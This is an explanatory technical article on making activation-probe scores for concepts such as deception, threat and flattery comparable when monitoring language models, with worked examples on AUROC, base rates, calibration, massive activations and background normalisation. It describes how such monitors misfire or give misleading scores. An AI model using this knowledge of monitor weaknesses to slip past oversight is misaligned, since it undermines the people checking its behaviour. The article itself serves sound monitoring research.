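# Making concept probe scores comparable across concepts

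## What a concept probe's score is, and what it would mean to compare two of them

A concept probe is a small classifier that reads the internal activity of a neural network and returns a number for how strongly some concept, such as deception or threat, appears to be present. Researchers use probes to study what networks represent, and lately also to monitor language models as they run. Probes are attractive for monitoring mostly because they need little extra computation, since they reuse numbers that the model has to compute anyway. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) reports that probes use about a million times less computation than medium-sized language models doing the same job.

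A monitoring system can have many probes, one for each concept its operator worries about. Suppose the deception probe and the threat probe both return 3 on the same conversation. Whether those scores are equally alarming, and whether both probes can share a cut-off, depends on where the scores come from and what we mean by "equally alarming".

### From activations to a score

A language model processes text in layers, and at each layer it computes a list of numbers, called the activation x, for every token (a word or a piece of one). In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) studied models whose activations have between 3,584 and 5,120 entries. An activation can be pictured as a point in a space with one dimension per entry.

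Probing rests on the idea that some concepts correspond to directions in this space, so that moving x in one of those directions means more of the concept. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version of this idea, that networks represent every feature as a direction, from a weak version, that they represent some features that way. The strong version looks false, because language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. But a probe only needs its own concept to correspond to a direction, and whether it does depends on how one defines the concept. In a network trained on the board game Othello, linear probes told black stones from white with 62–75% accuracy, but told "my" stones from "your" stones with 99% accuracy.

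To build a probe, one collects activations from inputs that contain the concept (positives) and inputs that do not (negatives), and finds a direction w that tells them apart. The raw score of a new activation is then

w·x + b,

where w·x multiplies matching entries of the two lists and adds up the products, and b is a fixed offset. A toy case in two dimensions: with w = (3, 4), b = −5 and x = (2, 1), the score is 6 + 4 − 5 = 5. The points that score exactly zero form a flat boundary, and the score is the distance of x from that boundary, with a sign for the side, times the length of w. Here w has length 5, so x sits one unit from the boundary. Moving x at right angles to w changes nothing.

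Some researchers use the cosine similarity instead, which divides out both lengths:

cos(w, x) = w·x / (‖w‖ ‖x‖).

In the toy case, the cosine is 10 / (5 × √5), or about 0.89. Cosines for different concepts need not be on a common scale, even though they all lie between −1 and 1.

Two recipes for w dominate. The simpler takes the difference of the class means, w = μ⁺ − μ⁻, the average positive activation minus the average negative one. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, call this a mass-mean probe. It involves no training and supplies no offset, so anyone who wants a yes-or-no answer has to find b separately; *A Language Model's Guide Through Latent Space*, for instance, a 2024 paper, keeps w and fits b by logistic regression. The other recipe is logistic regression from the start. It searches for the w and b that push

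σ(w·x + b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

towards 1 on the positives and towards 0 on the negatives. The output of σ has the form of a probability, and a raw score of zero corresponds to one half.

The recipes can give different directions. Marks and Tegmark describe a case where the directions for truth and an unrelated feature are not quite perpendicular. The difference of means recovers the truth direction. Logistic regression tilts w away from the unrelated feature, because this separates the training examples better. In their experiments, probes from the two recipes classified about equally well.

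Even a single concept in a single model has no one natural score, because the number depends on the kind of probe and on how it combines tokens. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) trained logistic regression and mass-mean probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for deception, high-stakes situations and sycophancy (agreeing with a user against the facts). They point out that logistic regression centres its scores on zero and the raw mass-mean projection does not, so a threshold for one is meaningless for the other. A probe must also combine the many tokens of a conversation into one score, by averaging the token scores, taking the highest, or learning a weight for each token.

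Also, w may not track the intended concept at all. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained probes for 148 kinds of object in an image-recognition network. For each object, they collected images that the probe flagged even though the object was absent, and trained a second probe with those images as its positive examples. None of the second probes' training images contained the object, yet these probes averaged 74% accuracy at detecting it, compared with 81% for the ordinary ones. Evidently, much of what an ordinary probe detects is the object's usual surroundings. Rescaling the scores cannot fix this, and everything below assumes that each probe roughly measures the concept it is labeled with.

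### Measuring a single probe

Take ten chatbot replies, five honest and five deceptive, and a deception probe that gives these scores:

| Replies | Scores |
|---|---|
| Honest | −1, −1, 0, 1, 1 |
| Deceptive | 1, 1, 2, 3, 3 |

To act on the scores, an operator picks a threshold and flags everything that scores above it. At a threshold of 1.5, the probe flags three of the five deceptive replies (a 60% detection rate) and none of the honest ones (a 0% false-positive rate). Lowering the threshold to 0.5 raises the detection rate to 100% and the false-positive rate to 40%.

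AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, with ties counting as half. The ten replies make 25 pairs of one deceptive and one honest reply. The deceptive reply scores higher in 21 pairs and ties in 4, so the AUROC is 23/25, or 0.92. A perfect probe gets 1, and a probe that scores at random gets 0.5 on average.

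Separation, or d′, is the distance between the two class means divided by the standard deviation within each class. Here the means are 2 and 0 and the standard deviation is 1, so d′ = 2. If both classes are normally distributed with the same standard deviation, each of the two measures can be calculated from the other. Measured in within-class standard deviations, the difference between a random positive score and a random negative one is then also normally distributed, with mean d′ and standard deviation √2. The chance that it exceeds zero is Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. For d′ = 2 this again gives 0.92.

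A probe with a high AUROC can still have a low detection rate at a strict threshold. The best probes of McKenzie and colleagues averaged an AUROC above 0.91 across six datasets, but at a 1% false positive rate, the best one caught only 43% of the high-stakes cases.

None of these measures depends on the base rate, which is how often the concept occurs in the monitored inputs. Half of the ten replies in the example are deceptive, but that share was chosen for illustration, and in real traffic it might be one in a thousand. The base rate does change precision, the share of flagged inputs that really contain the concept. In *Performance metrics in machine learning*, Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) consider a classifier with a fixed detection rate of 80% and a fixed false-positive rate of 10%. Its precision is 0.889 when half of all cases are positive, 0.471 when one in ten is, and 0.008 when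 one in a thousand is. In that last case, more than 99 of every 100 alarms are false.

### Three ways for two scores to match

Two scores from different probes might be equally rare, meaning that the same share of background inputs scores higher on each probe. Background inputs are ordinary inputs where the concept is absent or nearly absent. Equal rarity matters to someone who can review only a fixed number of alarms each day. Measuring it requires background inputs but no examples of the concept, and the result depends heavily on which inputs count as background. When Tsatsos ran probes for harmful requests at their default threshold of zero, the probes flagged 0% to 3% of everyday instructions but 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded dangerous.

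Equal scores could also mean that each lies the same fraction of the way from its concept's average negative score to its average positive score. On this scale, 0 is a typical input without the concept and 1 is a typical input with it. Bajwa and Poesio use the scale for steering, which means adding a probe's direction to a model's activations to change its behaviour. One unit of steering moves the average negative activation to the average positive one, which lets them plot deception, stakes and sycophancy on one axis. Of the senses of equal scores, this is the closest to "how much" of a concept is present, and it requires labelled examples of both classes.

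Finally, equal scores from two probes might mean equal probabilities, so that among inputs with that score, the same share contains each probe's concept. Someone weighing the harm of a missed case against the harm of a false alarm needs to know this probability. This sense of comparability is the most demanding because it requires the base rate as well as both sets of scores.

These are not the same in practice, as a made-up example with three concepts shows. For every concept, the negatives score N(0,1), a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Deceptive inputs score N(2,1) and make up 10% of traffic. Threats also score N(2,1) but make up only 0.1%. Flattery is as common as deception, but its probe is weaker, and flattering inputs score N(1,1). Suppose one input scores 3 on each probe.

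Bayes' rule gives the probabilities, and it is easiest in odds:

odds after seeing the score = odds before × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio at a score s is the height of the positives' curve at s divided by the height of the negatives' curve. A curve with mean m and standard deviation 1 has a height at s proportional to e^(−(s−m)²/2). For deception at s = 3, this gives e^(−0.5) for the positives and e^(−4.5) for the negatives, so the ratio is e⁴, or about 54.6. The odds before seeing the score are 0.1/0.9 = 0.111. Multiplying these odds by the likelihood ratio gives odds of 6.07, which is a probability of 6.07/7.07, or about 86%.

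Threat has the same likelihood ratio, 54.6, but its prior odds are 0.001/0.999, so its posterior odds are only 0.055, a probability of about 5%. For flattery, the positives' curve has height e^(−2) at a score of 3, so the likelihood ratio drops to e^2.5, about 12.2. The posterior odds are then 1.35, a probability of about 58%.

| Concept | Positives score | Base rate | Negatives above 3 | Position along the gap | Probability at a score of 3 |
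|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | N(2,1) | 10% | 0.13% | 1.5 | 86% |
| Threat | N(2,1) | 0.1% | 0.13% | 1.5 | 5% |
| Flattery | N(1,1) | 10% | 0.13% | 3.0 | 58% |

All three scores are equally rare. The deception and threat scores are also equally far along their gaps, but deception is probably present and the threat score is probably a false alarm. The flattery score is twice as far along its gap as the deception score, yet flattery is less likely to be present than deception. At a score of 3, deception has an 86% chance of being present. An input would have to score 4.5 on the flattery probe, or about 5.35 on the threat probe, for those concepts to have the same chance.

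Matching scores by position instead of rarity works no better. A flattery score of 1.5 is the same fraction of the way along its gap as a deception score of 3. But 6.7% of flattery's negatives score above 1.5, and the probability of flattery at that score is only 23%.

A little algebra shows why. Write z for the score in standard deviations above the negatives' mean, d′ for the separation and π for the base rate. With bell curves of equal width, the share of negatives scoring higher depends on z alone. The position along the gap is z/d′. The logarithm of the odds that the concept is present is

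ln(π/(1−π)) + d′z − d′²/2.

If two concepts have the same d′, scores that match in rarity therefore also match in position, and if the concepts also share a base rate, those scores imply the same probability. There is no particular reason to expect real concepts to share a d′ or a base rate. Real scores may not follow bell curves, in which case the formula changes but still depends on separation and base rate.

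A logistic-regression probe outputs a probability, but that probability applies to the mix of inputs in its training data, which usually has about as many positives as negatives. With even prior odds, the likelihood ratio of 54.6 gives a probability of 98%, so a well-fitted probe would report 98% for both the deception input and the threat input. The true probabilities in the example are 86% and 5%. Probes can also be poorly fitted. McKenzie and colleagues tested their probes on evaluation sets that were half high-stakes, where the base rate should have caused no trouble, and found that the stated probabilities were mostly too low, by amounts that varied across datasets. Turning scores into reliable probabilities takes a separate step with its own data.

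The probability at a score also differs from the precision above it. Among inputs that score exactly 3 for deception, 86% are deceptive. Among all inputs that score 3 or more, about 93% are, because deception is more likely at higher scores. For threat, the two figures are 5% and 11%. An operator who treats a threshold's precision as the probability for an input that barely crossed it will be too confident.

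### What AUROC leaves out

Papers on probes mostly report AUROC, but two probes with the same AUROC don't necessarily have interchangeable scores. In the example above, the deception and threat probes both have an AUROC of 0.92, yet a score of 3 corresponds to a probability of 86% for one and 5% for the other.

AUROC measures how often a positive example outscores a negative one on the same probe, so it depends only on the order of the scores. Any function that always increases, such as multiplying by ten, preserves that order and so leaves the AUROC unchanged, as a short proof in *proxymate* (2026) shows. Multiplying all the deception scores by ten and leaving the threat scores alone would therefore change neither AUROC, but it would remove any match between the two scales.

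Baygin and colleagues built a numerical example in which three versions of one set of predicted probabilities all have an AUROC of 0.825, but their calibration slopes are 2.08, 1.04 and 0.52. The ideal slope is 1, so the probabilities are not nearly extreme enough in the first version, about right in the second and far too extreme in the third.

The cosines that search engines use to judge whether two texts are alike have a similar problem. Tacheny (2026), in *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?*, compared six text encoders on the same pairs of sentences. All six ordered the pairs about equally well, with rank correlations against human judgement between 0.813 and 0.864. But the pairs to which one encoder gave a cosine near 0.8 had an average human similarity rating of 0.763 on a scale from 0 to 1, while those to which another gave a cosine near 0.8 averaged 0.189. This is only an analogy for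 concept probes, but it shows that good ordering and a bounded scale are not enough to make values comparable.

*When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi, 2026) gives an extreme example in which the score is 4G + Y, where G is the number of the group an input belongs to and Y is 1 for positives and 0 for negatives. The paper's groups are populations or tasks that share one target, but the arithmetic is the same if each group is a concept. If deception is group 1 and threat is group 2, deception scores are 4 or 5 and threat scores are 8 or 9. Each probe has a perfect AUROC of 1, yet every harmless input scores higher on the threat probe than any lie does on the deception probe. If ten such groups are pooled in equal numbers, each with as many positives as negatives, the AUROC of the combined list is 0.55, barely better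 than chance.

Real scores are rarely as bad as the constructed ones, but they can show the same effect. Movahhedrad and colleagues also examined 35 methods for scoring a language model's uncertainty on four question-answering tasks, which gave 595 pairs of methods to compare. In 66 of those pairs, one method had the higher AUROC on every task separately but the lower AUROC on some mixture of the tasks.

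An operator who only ranks deception scores against each other, and sends the top few for review, doesn't need a common scale, so AUROC is a reasonable measure. Movahhedrad and colleagues acknowledge that averaging the AUROC of each task is the right summary when nobody compares scores across tasks. But when several concepts share a review queue or a threshold, a positive for one concept competes with negatives for another, and a separate AUROC for each concept leaves out those pairs. An AUROC over the pooled scores includes them, so it can reveal that one probe's false alarms rank above another probe's real cases. However, putting every score through the same increasing function leaves the pooled AUROC unchanged, so even a perfect value doesn't show whether a score of 3 means 86% or 5%.

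## Why equal raw scores can mean different things

In the example of deception, threats and flattery, the background scores (those of the negatives) followed N(0,1) for all three concepts. For real probes, the mean and spread of the background scores depend on the probe's direction w, so they usually differ between concepts.

### The mean and spread of a linear score

Let μ be the average activation over background inputs. Let Σ be their covariance matrix, a table with the variance of each entry of x on the diagonal and the covariance of each pair of entries elsewhere. Because the score is linear, the average score is just the score of the average activation:

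mean = w·μ + b.

For the variance, subtract this mean from the score. The offset b cancels and leaves w·(x − μ), a weighted sum of how far each entry lies from its own average. Squaring the sum gives one term for every pair of entries i and j, namely wᵢwⱼ(xᵢ − μᵢ)(xⱼ − μⱼ). The average of that term over the background is wᵢwⱼΣᵢⱼ, and adding up all the terms gives

variance = wᵀΣw.

Neither formula assumes that the scores follow a bell curve.

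Suppose activations have two uncorrelated entries with mean zero and variances 9 and 1, so Σ = diag(9,1). Concept A has the direction (1,0) and concept B the direction (0,1), both with b = 0. The two directions have the same length, but the scores have a standard deviation of 3 for A and 1 for B. A raw score of 3 is therefore one standard deviation above the mean for A and three for B. If the scores are normally distributed, a shared threshold of 3 would cause false alarms on about 16% of harmless background inputs for A and 0.13% for B. A would need a threshold of 9 to match B's false alarm rate.

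Directions between the axes fall between these extremes. For w = (0.6, 0.8), the variance is 0.36 × 9 + 0.64 × 1 = 3.88, and about 6% of background scores are above 3.

Giving every entry the same variance doesn't solve the problem, because correlations matter too. Suppose both entries have variance 1 and their covariance is 0.9. Scores then have variance 1.9 along (1,1)/√2 but only 0.1 along (1,−1)/√2, so the first probe's background scores are spread more than four times as widely as the second's. Only whitening, which also removes the correlations, gives every direction the same spread.

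Equal raw scores can also mean different things because the probes' average background scores differ. If the average activation in the diag(9,1) example moves to (2,0), probe A gives the background an average score of 2. A score of 3 is then only a third of a standard deviation above average, and 37% of background inputs score higher. B's scores don't change. An offset of b = −2 would bring A's average background score back to zero, but standard methods don't choose b to do this. Logistic regression, for instance, usually gives the negatives an average score below zero, by an amount that depends on how far apart the two classes are. Converting each raw score to a z-score removes the differences in both mean and spread.

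How much the spread of scores can differ between concepts depends on the model. For directions of length 1, the variance of the scores lies between the variance along the data's narrowest direction and the variance along its widest. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports that in some language models, one or two directions account for 50–90% of the variance in the middle layers, while in others it takes hundreds of directions to account for as much. In a model of the first kind, a concept direction with even a small component along a dominant direction will have a much wider spread of background scores than one orthogonal to it.

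### The length of the weights

Multiplying w and b by ten doesn't change the ranking of the inputs or the boundary at zero, so a probe can work equally well with a w of any length. The length of w depends on the recipe and the training data.

In a mass-mean probe, w is the difference between the class means, μ⁺ − μ⁻, so its length is the distance between them. The gap between the average positive and negative scores is w·(μ⁺ − μ⁻) = w·w, the square of that distance. If one concept's class means are twice as far apart as another's, the gap between its average scores is four times as large. If the data vary equally along both concepts' directions, the spread of its scores is twice as large, so the separation d′ only doubles.

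People do read such scores as strengths. In *Retrieval is Enough* (2026), for example, an AI agent investigates a model's activations with a set of tools. To test for a named concept, the agent writes 25 pairs of sentences that differ only in that concept, takes the difference between the mean activations of the two sides as the direction, and computes its dot product with the activation being tested. According to the agent's instructions, the sign shows which side of the concept the activation leans towards, and the magnitude shows how strongly. This is a sensible way to compare two activations on one concept, but across concepts the magnitude also depends on how far apart the two means happened to be for each concept.

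The problem is worse for logistic regression, where the weight vector w may have no best length. Suppose a probe separates its training data perfectly, scoring every positive example 1 and every negative example −1. The training loss for each example is ln(1 + e^−1), or 0.313. Doubling w and b reduces it to 0.127, and multiplying them by ten reduces it to 0.00005. Scaling them up further always lowers the loss, so the weights grow until the optimiser stops.

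Perfect separation is common because activations often have far more entries than there are training examples. With that many dimensions, a flat boundary can almost always separate two groups of points, even if the labels are random. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues trained each probe on 50 images with the object and 50 without, and all 148 concepts were perfectly separable. The probes still made many mistakes on new images, so the perfect fit was little evidence of how well the network represents the object. They concluded that the length of the weight vector is hard to interpret and kept only its direction.

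The usual remedy is regularisation, a penalty on long weight vectors. In *RAPTOR*, Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) add (λ/2)‖w‖² to the loss, which restores a finite solution. For each model, layer and concept, they try several values of λ and keep the one with the highest accuracy on held-out data. This is a reasonable way to get an accurate probe, but accuracy depends only on which side of the boundary each example falls, so the procedure doesn't push the probes for two concepts towards the same length.

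Moving an activation one unit along a probe's direction raises the raw score by exactly ‖w‖. From the boundary, where the probability is 50%, this move raises the probability to 88% for a probe of length 2 and to 62% for a probe of length 0.5. Gao and colleagues rescale their directions to length 1 before using them for steering. This removes the effect of λ on the length but does not correct for the unequal spreads in the diag(9,1) example, where both directions already had length 1.

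### A few very large entries

The variance of activations is often concentrated because a few entries, called massive activations, are enormous. *Model Internal Sleuthing* found values of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, while the largest values in Llama-3-8B reached only 30–40, in the final layers. In the GPT and Pythia models that *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) examined, massive activations appear in early layers and then persist. They persist because each layer adds its output to a running sum, the residual stream, so a huge value that enters the sum remains in later layers. The inputs to a probe on a middle or late layer are therefore likely to include massive activations in any model that has them.

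Massive activations are nearly constant, so they affect the mean of a probe's scores even more than the spread. *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction* (2026) notes that in models with strong massive activations, the average activation is concentrated on those few entries. If one entry averages 8,000 with a standard deviation of 80, while all others stay in single digits, a weight of 0.01 on that entry adds 80 to a probe's mean score, and a weight of −0.01 subtracts 80. Two nearly identical directions can therefore have background means 160 apart, unless their offsets make up for it.

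Large entries can also distort the direction itself. If an entry has a standard deviation of 80 and each class has 25 independent examples, chance alone would typically shift the difference between the two class averages by about 80 × √(2/25), or 23. A real difference of one or two in the small entries would be tiny by comparison, so the mass-mean direction would mostly reflect noise.

A similar effect may explain a result in *Don't Ask* (2026), which compares language models' numerical ratings of their own states, such as wellbeing, with probes for the same concepts. Each probe's direction comes from the model's responses to 20–24 neutral questions, answered under two system prompts that define opposite poles of the concept. In one model, activation variance was concentrated in a single entry of the activation vector. Unless the researchers normalised the activations, the separation between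 the poles collapsed or changed sign across whole ranges of layers. At those layers, the raw scores were useless even for ranking inputs on one concept.

Many researchers, including Gao and colleagues and Tsatsos, standardise each entry before training by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. This stops a probe from giving an entry more weight merely because its values are large. But it doesn't remove the correlations between entries, so the spread of the final score still depends on the probe's direction.

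### The length of the activation

Without the offset, a raw score is the cosine of the angle between w and x multiplied by their lengths. If two activations point the same way and one is twice as long, the longer one scores twice as high. On a single activation, ‖x‖ is the same for every probe, so it can't change which of two concepts has the higher projection. It matters when the scores come from different inputs or tokens, or when an operator compares them with a fixed threshold.

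Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, measured how much the length of activation vectors varies in seven language models, three quarters of the way through each network. At the last token of a prompt, the standard deviation of the length was 6–9% of its mean in the six Llama and Qwen models. In Gemma-2-9B it averaged 53% and ranged from 17% on biomedical questions to 88% on scientific papers. A fixed threshold on a raw projection would therefore be much less stable in Gemma than in the other models.

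The token's position matters even more. When Aparin and Gaintseva pooled all the tokens of a prompt, the standard deviation rose to between 100% and 479% of the mean. In the Llama and Qwen models, much of this variation comes from the first token, whose activation can be disproportionately long. If a probe takes the highest score over all tokens, the result may just be the first token's score.

They also tested whether the length carries any information about the concept. For each model they trained three linear probes: one on the raw activations, one on activations rescaled to length 1, and one that saw only the length. They did this on four datasets, one for truthfulness, one for toxicity and two for sentiment. In all 28 combinations, the accuracy of the unit-length probe was within 0.9 percentage points of the raw one. The probes that saw only the length got between 45% and 58% right,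 where guessing would get about half. Here are the results for three of the models on one of the sentiment datasets, SST-2:

| Model | Raw activation | Unit length | Length only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 92.5% | 92.4% | 53.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 91.5% | 91.4% | 51.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 71.6% | 71.0% | 48.8% |

For these concepts, discarding the activations' length barely reduces accuracy, even in Gemma, where length varies most. This is a good argument for rescaling activations. But each probe in this experiment dealt with one concept, and its accuracy depended only on its own boundary, so the experiment did not test whether a given score or cosine means the same thing for truthfulness as for toxicity.

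### What cosine similarity removes and what it leaves

*Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (Shafran, Geiger and Geva, 2025) compares features from different methods by how much more strongly each feature responds to sentences about its concept than to neutral sentences. It measures these responses with cosine similarity rather than projections because cosine similarity doesn't depend on the length of the activation vector or the feature vector. With projections, the ratio of the two responses would depend on the lengths of the activation vectors in each set of sentences.

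A cosine is still a linear score, only with the unit-length direction ŵ = w/‖w‖ and the unit-length activation u = x/‖x‖. The earlier formulas therefore apply again. If the unit-length activations have mean μᵤ and covariance Σᵤ, then over the background

mean = ŵ·μᵤ and variance = ŵᵀΣᵤŵ.

Both still depend on the concept's direction. Suppose the two entries in the diag(9,1) example belong to a much larger activation whose length is always about 100. Dividing by the lengths turns a raw score of 3 into a cosine of 0.03 for both concepts. It also shrinks the standard deviations by the same factor, to 0.03 and 0.01, so that cosine is still one standard deviation above the mean for A and three for B.

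The mean can distort ratios such as the one Shafran and colleagues use. If a feature's average cosine is 0.10 on sentences about its concept and 0.05 on neutral ones, the ratio is 2. Adding 0.20 to both averages lowers the ratio to 1.2, although the difference between them stays at 0.05.

Cosines would be directly comparable across concepts if activations pointed in all directions equally often. Every concept's background cosines would then have mean zero and standard deviation 1/√d, where d is the number of entries in an activation vector. For d = 4,096, the standard deviation would be 1/64, or about 0.016, so a cosine of 0.05 would be about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean for any concept. A model with most of its variance in one or two directions is very far from meeting this condition.

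Massive activations are particularly troublesome for cosines because a single entry can dominate both the dot product and the lengths. *Activation Quantization of Vision Encoders Needs Prefixing Registers* (2025) proves that adding an ever larger number to the same entry of two vectors pushes their cosine towards 1, while adding it to different entries pushes the cosine towards 0. For example, the vectors (0,1,0) and (0,0,1) are perpendicular, so their cosine is 0. Adding 10 to the first entry of each gives (10,1,0) and (10,0,1), whose cosine is 100/101, or about 0.99.

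The same thing can happen between a probe direction and an activation. If w has a large positive weight on an entry that is huge and positive in every activation, all inputs will have a high cosine with the concept. If w has no weight there, the huge entry lengthens x without adding to the dot product, and all the cosines shrink. For example, the activation (10,1,0) has a cosine of 0.10 with the direction (0,1,0), but without its large entry the cosine would be 1. One entry unrelated to either of two concepts can therefore give them very different ranges of cosines.

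Tsatsos found this instability when comparing directions between models. For each model, he computed a safety direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one, then took the cosine between a base model's direction and that of a model trained from it. In one model family, the raw cosines ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 depending on which prompts he held out. He attributed this to a few very large entries and did not interpret the cosines. When he first divided each entry by its standard deviation, using the base model's standard deviations instead of each model's own changed the cosines by at most 0.013 at the layers he used. He was comparing directions with each other rather than scoring inputs, but large entries can distort any cosine in the same way.

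### Signals that several probes share

Even if two probes have the same scale, they can give equal scores because both respond to the same thing, which may be neither of the concepts they are meant to detect.

Suppose that in the diag(9,1) example the first entry measures how confident the model is in its next word, and that two concepts have the directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8). The background scores of both probes have variance 3.88, so their scales match. Confidence contributes 0.36 × 9 = 3.24 of that variance, or 84%. An activation of (5, 0), which is high on confidence and neutral on everything else, scores 3 on both probes. The two probes' scores have a correlation of 0.67 over the background, even though the cosine between their directions is −0.28. Z-scores wouldn't help, since both scores would become 1.5.

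Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, measured how much of one kind of probe's signal comes from the model's confidence. The probes predicted the model's loss on each token, which is high when the model gave a low probability to the token that came next. In GPT-2, the probe scores had a rank correlation of 0.514 with the loss. The correlation dropped to 0.289 when Carmichael controlled for confidence, measured as the highest probability the model gave to any next token, and for the length of the activation. Confidence accounted for essentially all of the drop. Across 14 models, the controls removed 60.3% of the raw correlation on average (range 43.8% to 75.8%).

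These figures cover a single target, which is bound to be related to confidence because confident predictions are usually better. A deception probe might depend on confidence much less. Still, the result shows that a probe can predict its target well while most of its signal comes from something simpler, so an operator with several probes should check whether they share such a component. Related concepts can also overlap. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found a cosine of 0.44 between their directions for sinks and toilets, so a bathroom scene may well raise both scores.

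A test with images shows both problems at once, the shared signal and the mismatched scale. CLIP is a model that turns images and texts into vectors in one common space, and the cosine between an image and the name of a concept serves as a score for that concept. The text vector plays the role of w, so nobody has to train a probe. Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models*, asked whether this score responds to the concept itself or to its usual company. They picked concepts that are typical of one class of images and absent from another, such as an architectural element that belongs to one style of monument. They then compared images of the first class that show the concept, images of the first class that don't, and images of the second class. The average scores, which appear to be cosines multiplied by 100, were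 as follows:

| Dataset | Typical class, concept present | Typical class, concept absent | Other class, concept absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| MonumAI (monuments) | 18.16 | 18.09 | 16.71 |
| CUB (birds) | 15.58 | 15.61 | 12.73 |
| ImageNet (everyday objects) | 19.35 | 19.18 | 14.82 |

Whether the concept was visible made almost no difference to the score. The gap was 0.07 points for monuments, and for birds the images without the concept scored slightly higher. Changing the class lowered the score by 1.4 to 4.4 points. Kazmierczak and colleagues also drew the groups of images repeatedly and counted how often the group without the concept had the higher average. This happened in 40% of draws for monuments and ImageNet, and in 50% for birds, the rate expected by chance.

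The datasets' scales don't match either. Monuments of the wrong style, which lack the element, averaged 16.71, while birds with the relevant part clearly visible averaged 15.58. A shared threshold of 16 would flag the typical monument without the element and miss the typical bird with the part. Each average covers several concepts, and the images differ too, so it's unclear how much of the mismatch comes from the concepts themselves. Subtracting each dataset's background mean would correct the mismatch, but the monuments with and without the element would still be only 0.07 points apart.

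## Normalising each concept's scores against background inputs

An operator who has no examples of a concept can still measure how its probe scores ordinary inputs. The first step is to collect n background inputs, run the model on them and score each one with every probe, combining the tokens exactly as the live monitor does. Each concept then has its own list of n background scores. Four methods use this list to convert a new raw score s:

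- Baseline subtraction takes the mean of the background scores, m, and returns s − m.
- The z-score also takes their standard deviation, sd, and returns (s − m) / sd.
- Min-max scaling takes the lowest and highest background scores and returns (s − lowest) / (highest − lowest).
- The percentile method counts the background scores that are at least as high as s and returns the empirical p-value, p = (1 + count) / (n + 1).

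A low p-value means that few background inputs score as high. Here is what the methods do to a raw score of 7 on two made-up probes with ten background scores each:

| | Probe A | Probe B |
|---|---|---|
| Background scores | 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 13 | 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6 |
| Baseline subtraction | 3 | 3 |
| z-score | 0.94 | 2.12 |
| Min-max | 0.50 | 1.25 |
| Empirical p-value | 2/11 = 0.18 | 1/11 = 0.09 |

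Both probes have a background mean of 4, so subtracting it doesn't separate them. Under the other three methods, the score is more unusual on probe B, though by different amounts.

Baseline subtraction gives the average background input a score of zero on every probe. This alone doesn't make scores comparable in any of the three senses, because their spreads can still differ. Z-scores also give the background scores the same spread on every probe. Equal z-scores are equally rare among background inputs if the background distributions have the same shape. They lie equally far along the gap between negatives and positives only if the concepts also have the same separation d′.

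Min-max scaling doesn't give a position along that gap either, because its upper anchor is the most extreme background input, not a typical positive. *CHOQOLATE* (Kazmierczak, Cohen and Clausel, 2026) uses it to put CLIP's concept scores on a scale from 0 to 1, with the minimum and maximum taken from the training images. Its classifier then takes the smaller or the larger of two concepts' scaled scores, which makes most sense if a score of 0.6 means roughly the same thing for both.

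Only the percentile method ensures that equal scores are equally rare among background inputs, whatever the shape of each concept's score distribution. None of the four methods can ensure that equal scores mean the concepts are equally likely to be present, because they use neither positive examples nor base rates.

The added 1s in the p-value count the new input as one more member of the background. If it is an ordinary input, each of the n + 1 inputs is equally likely to have the highest score, so the new input has the highest score with probability 1/(n + 1), which is also the p-value it then gets. Without the added 1s, its p-value would be zero, even though an ordinary input can score that high by chance. More generally, an ordinary input gets a p-value of t or less with probability at most t.

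This guarantee requires the new input and the background inputs to be exchangeable, which means that shuffling them wouldn't change their joint distribution. *Identities, Not Pairs* (Khazem, 2026) shows a less obvious way for a background to violate this, using systems that decide whether two images show the same thing. Operators usually set the threshold for these systems from the scores of all mismatched pairs in a calibration set. Each image appears in many pairs, so one image that resembles many others raises many scores at once. Thresholds set this way accepted mismatches at up to 2.87 times the intended rate. The same problem can arise with tokens, because 10,000 tokens from twenty conversations contain much less information about rare scores than 10,000 separate conversations do.

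### Equal z-scores with unequal rarity

Three hypothetical probes each have background scores with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The first probe's scores are normally distributed. The second probe's scores are skewed and follow an exponential distribution starting at −1, so the share above z is e^−(z+1). The third probe's scores are symmetric with heavy tails and follow a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, rescaled to a standard deviation of 1.

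| Background scores | Share above z = 3 | z that 1% exceed | z that 0.1% exceed | Min-max value of z = 3, n = 1,000 | Same, n = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.13% | 2.33 | 3.09 | 0.97 | 0.84 |
| Skewed | 1.8% | 3.61 | 5.91 | 0.55 | 0.34 |
| Heavy-tailed | 0.69% | 2.62 | 5.90 | 0.72 | 0.55 |

Z-scores above 3 are nearly fourteen times as common on the skewed probe as on the normal one. No fixed correction factor would solve this, because the probes rank differently at different thresholds. At z = 1, the normal probe has the most background inputs above the threshold (16%) and the heavy-tailed probe has the fewest (9%). Subtracting a baseline wouldn't help either, because the probes' means and spreads already match.

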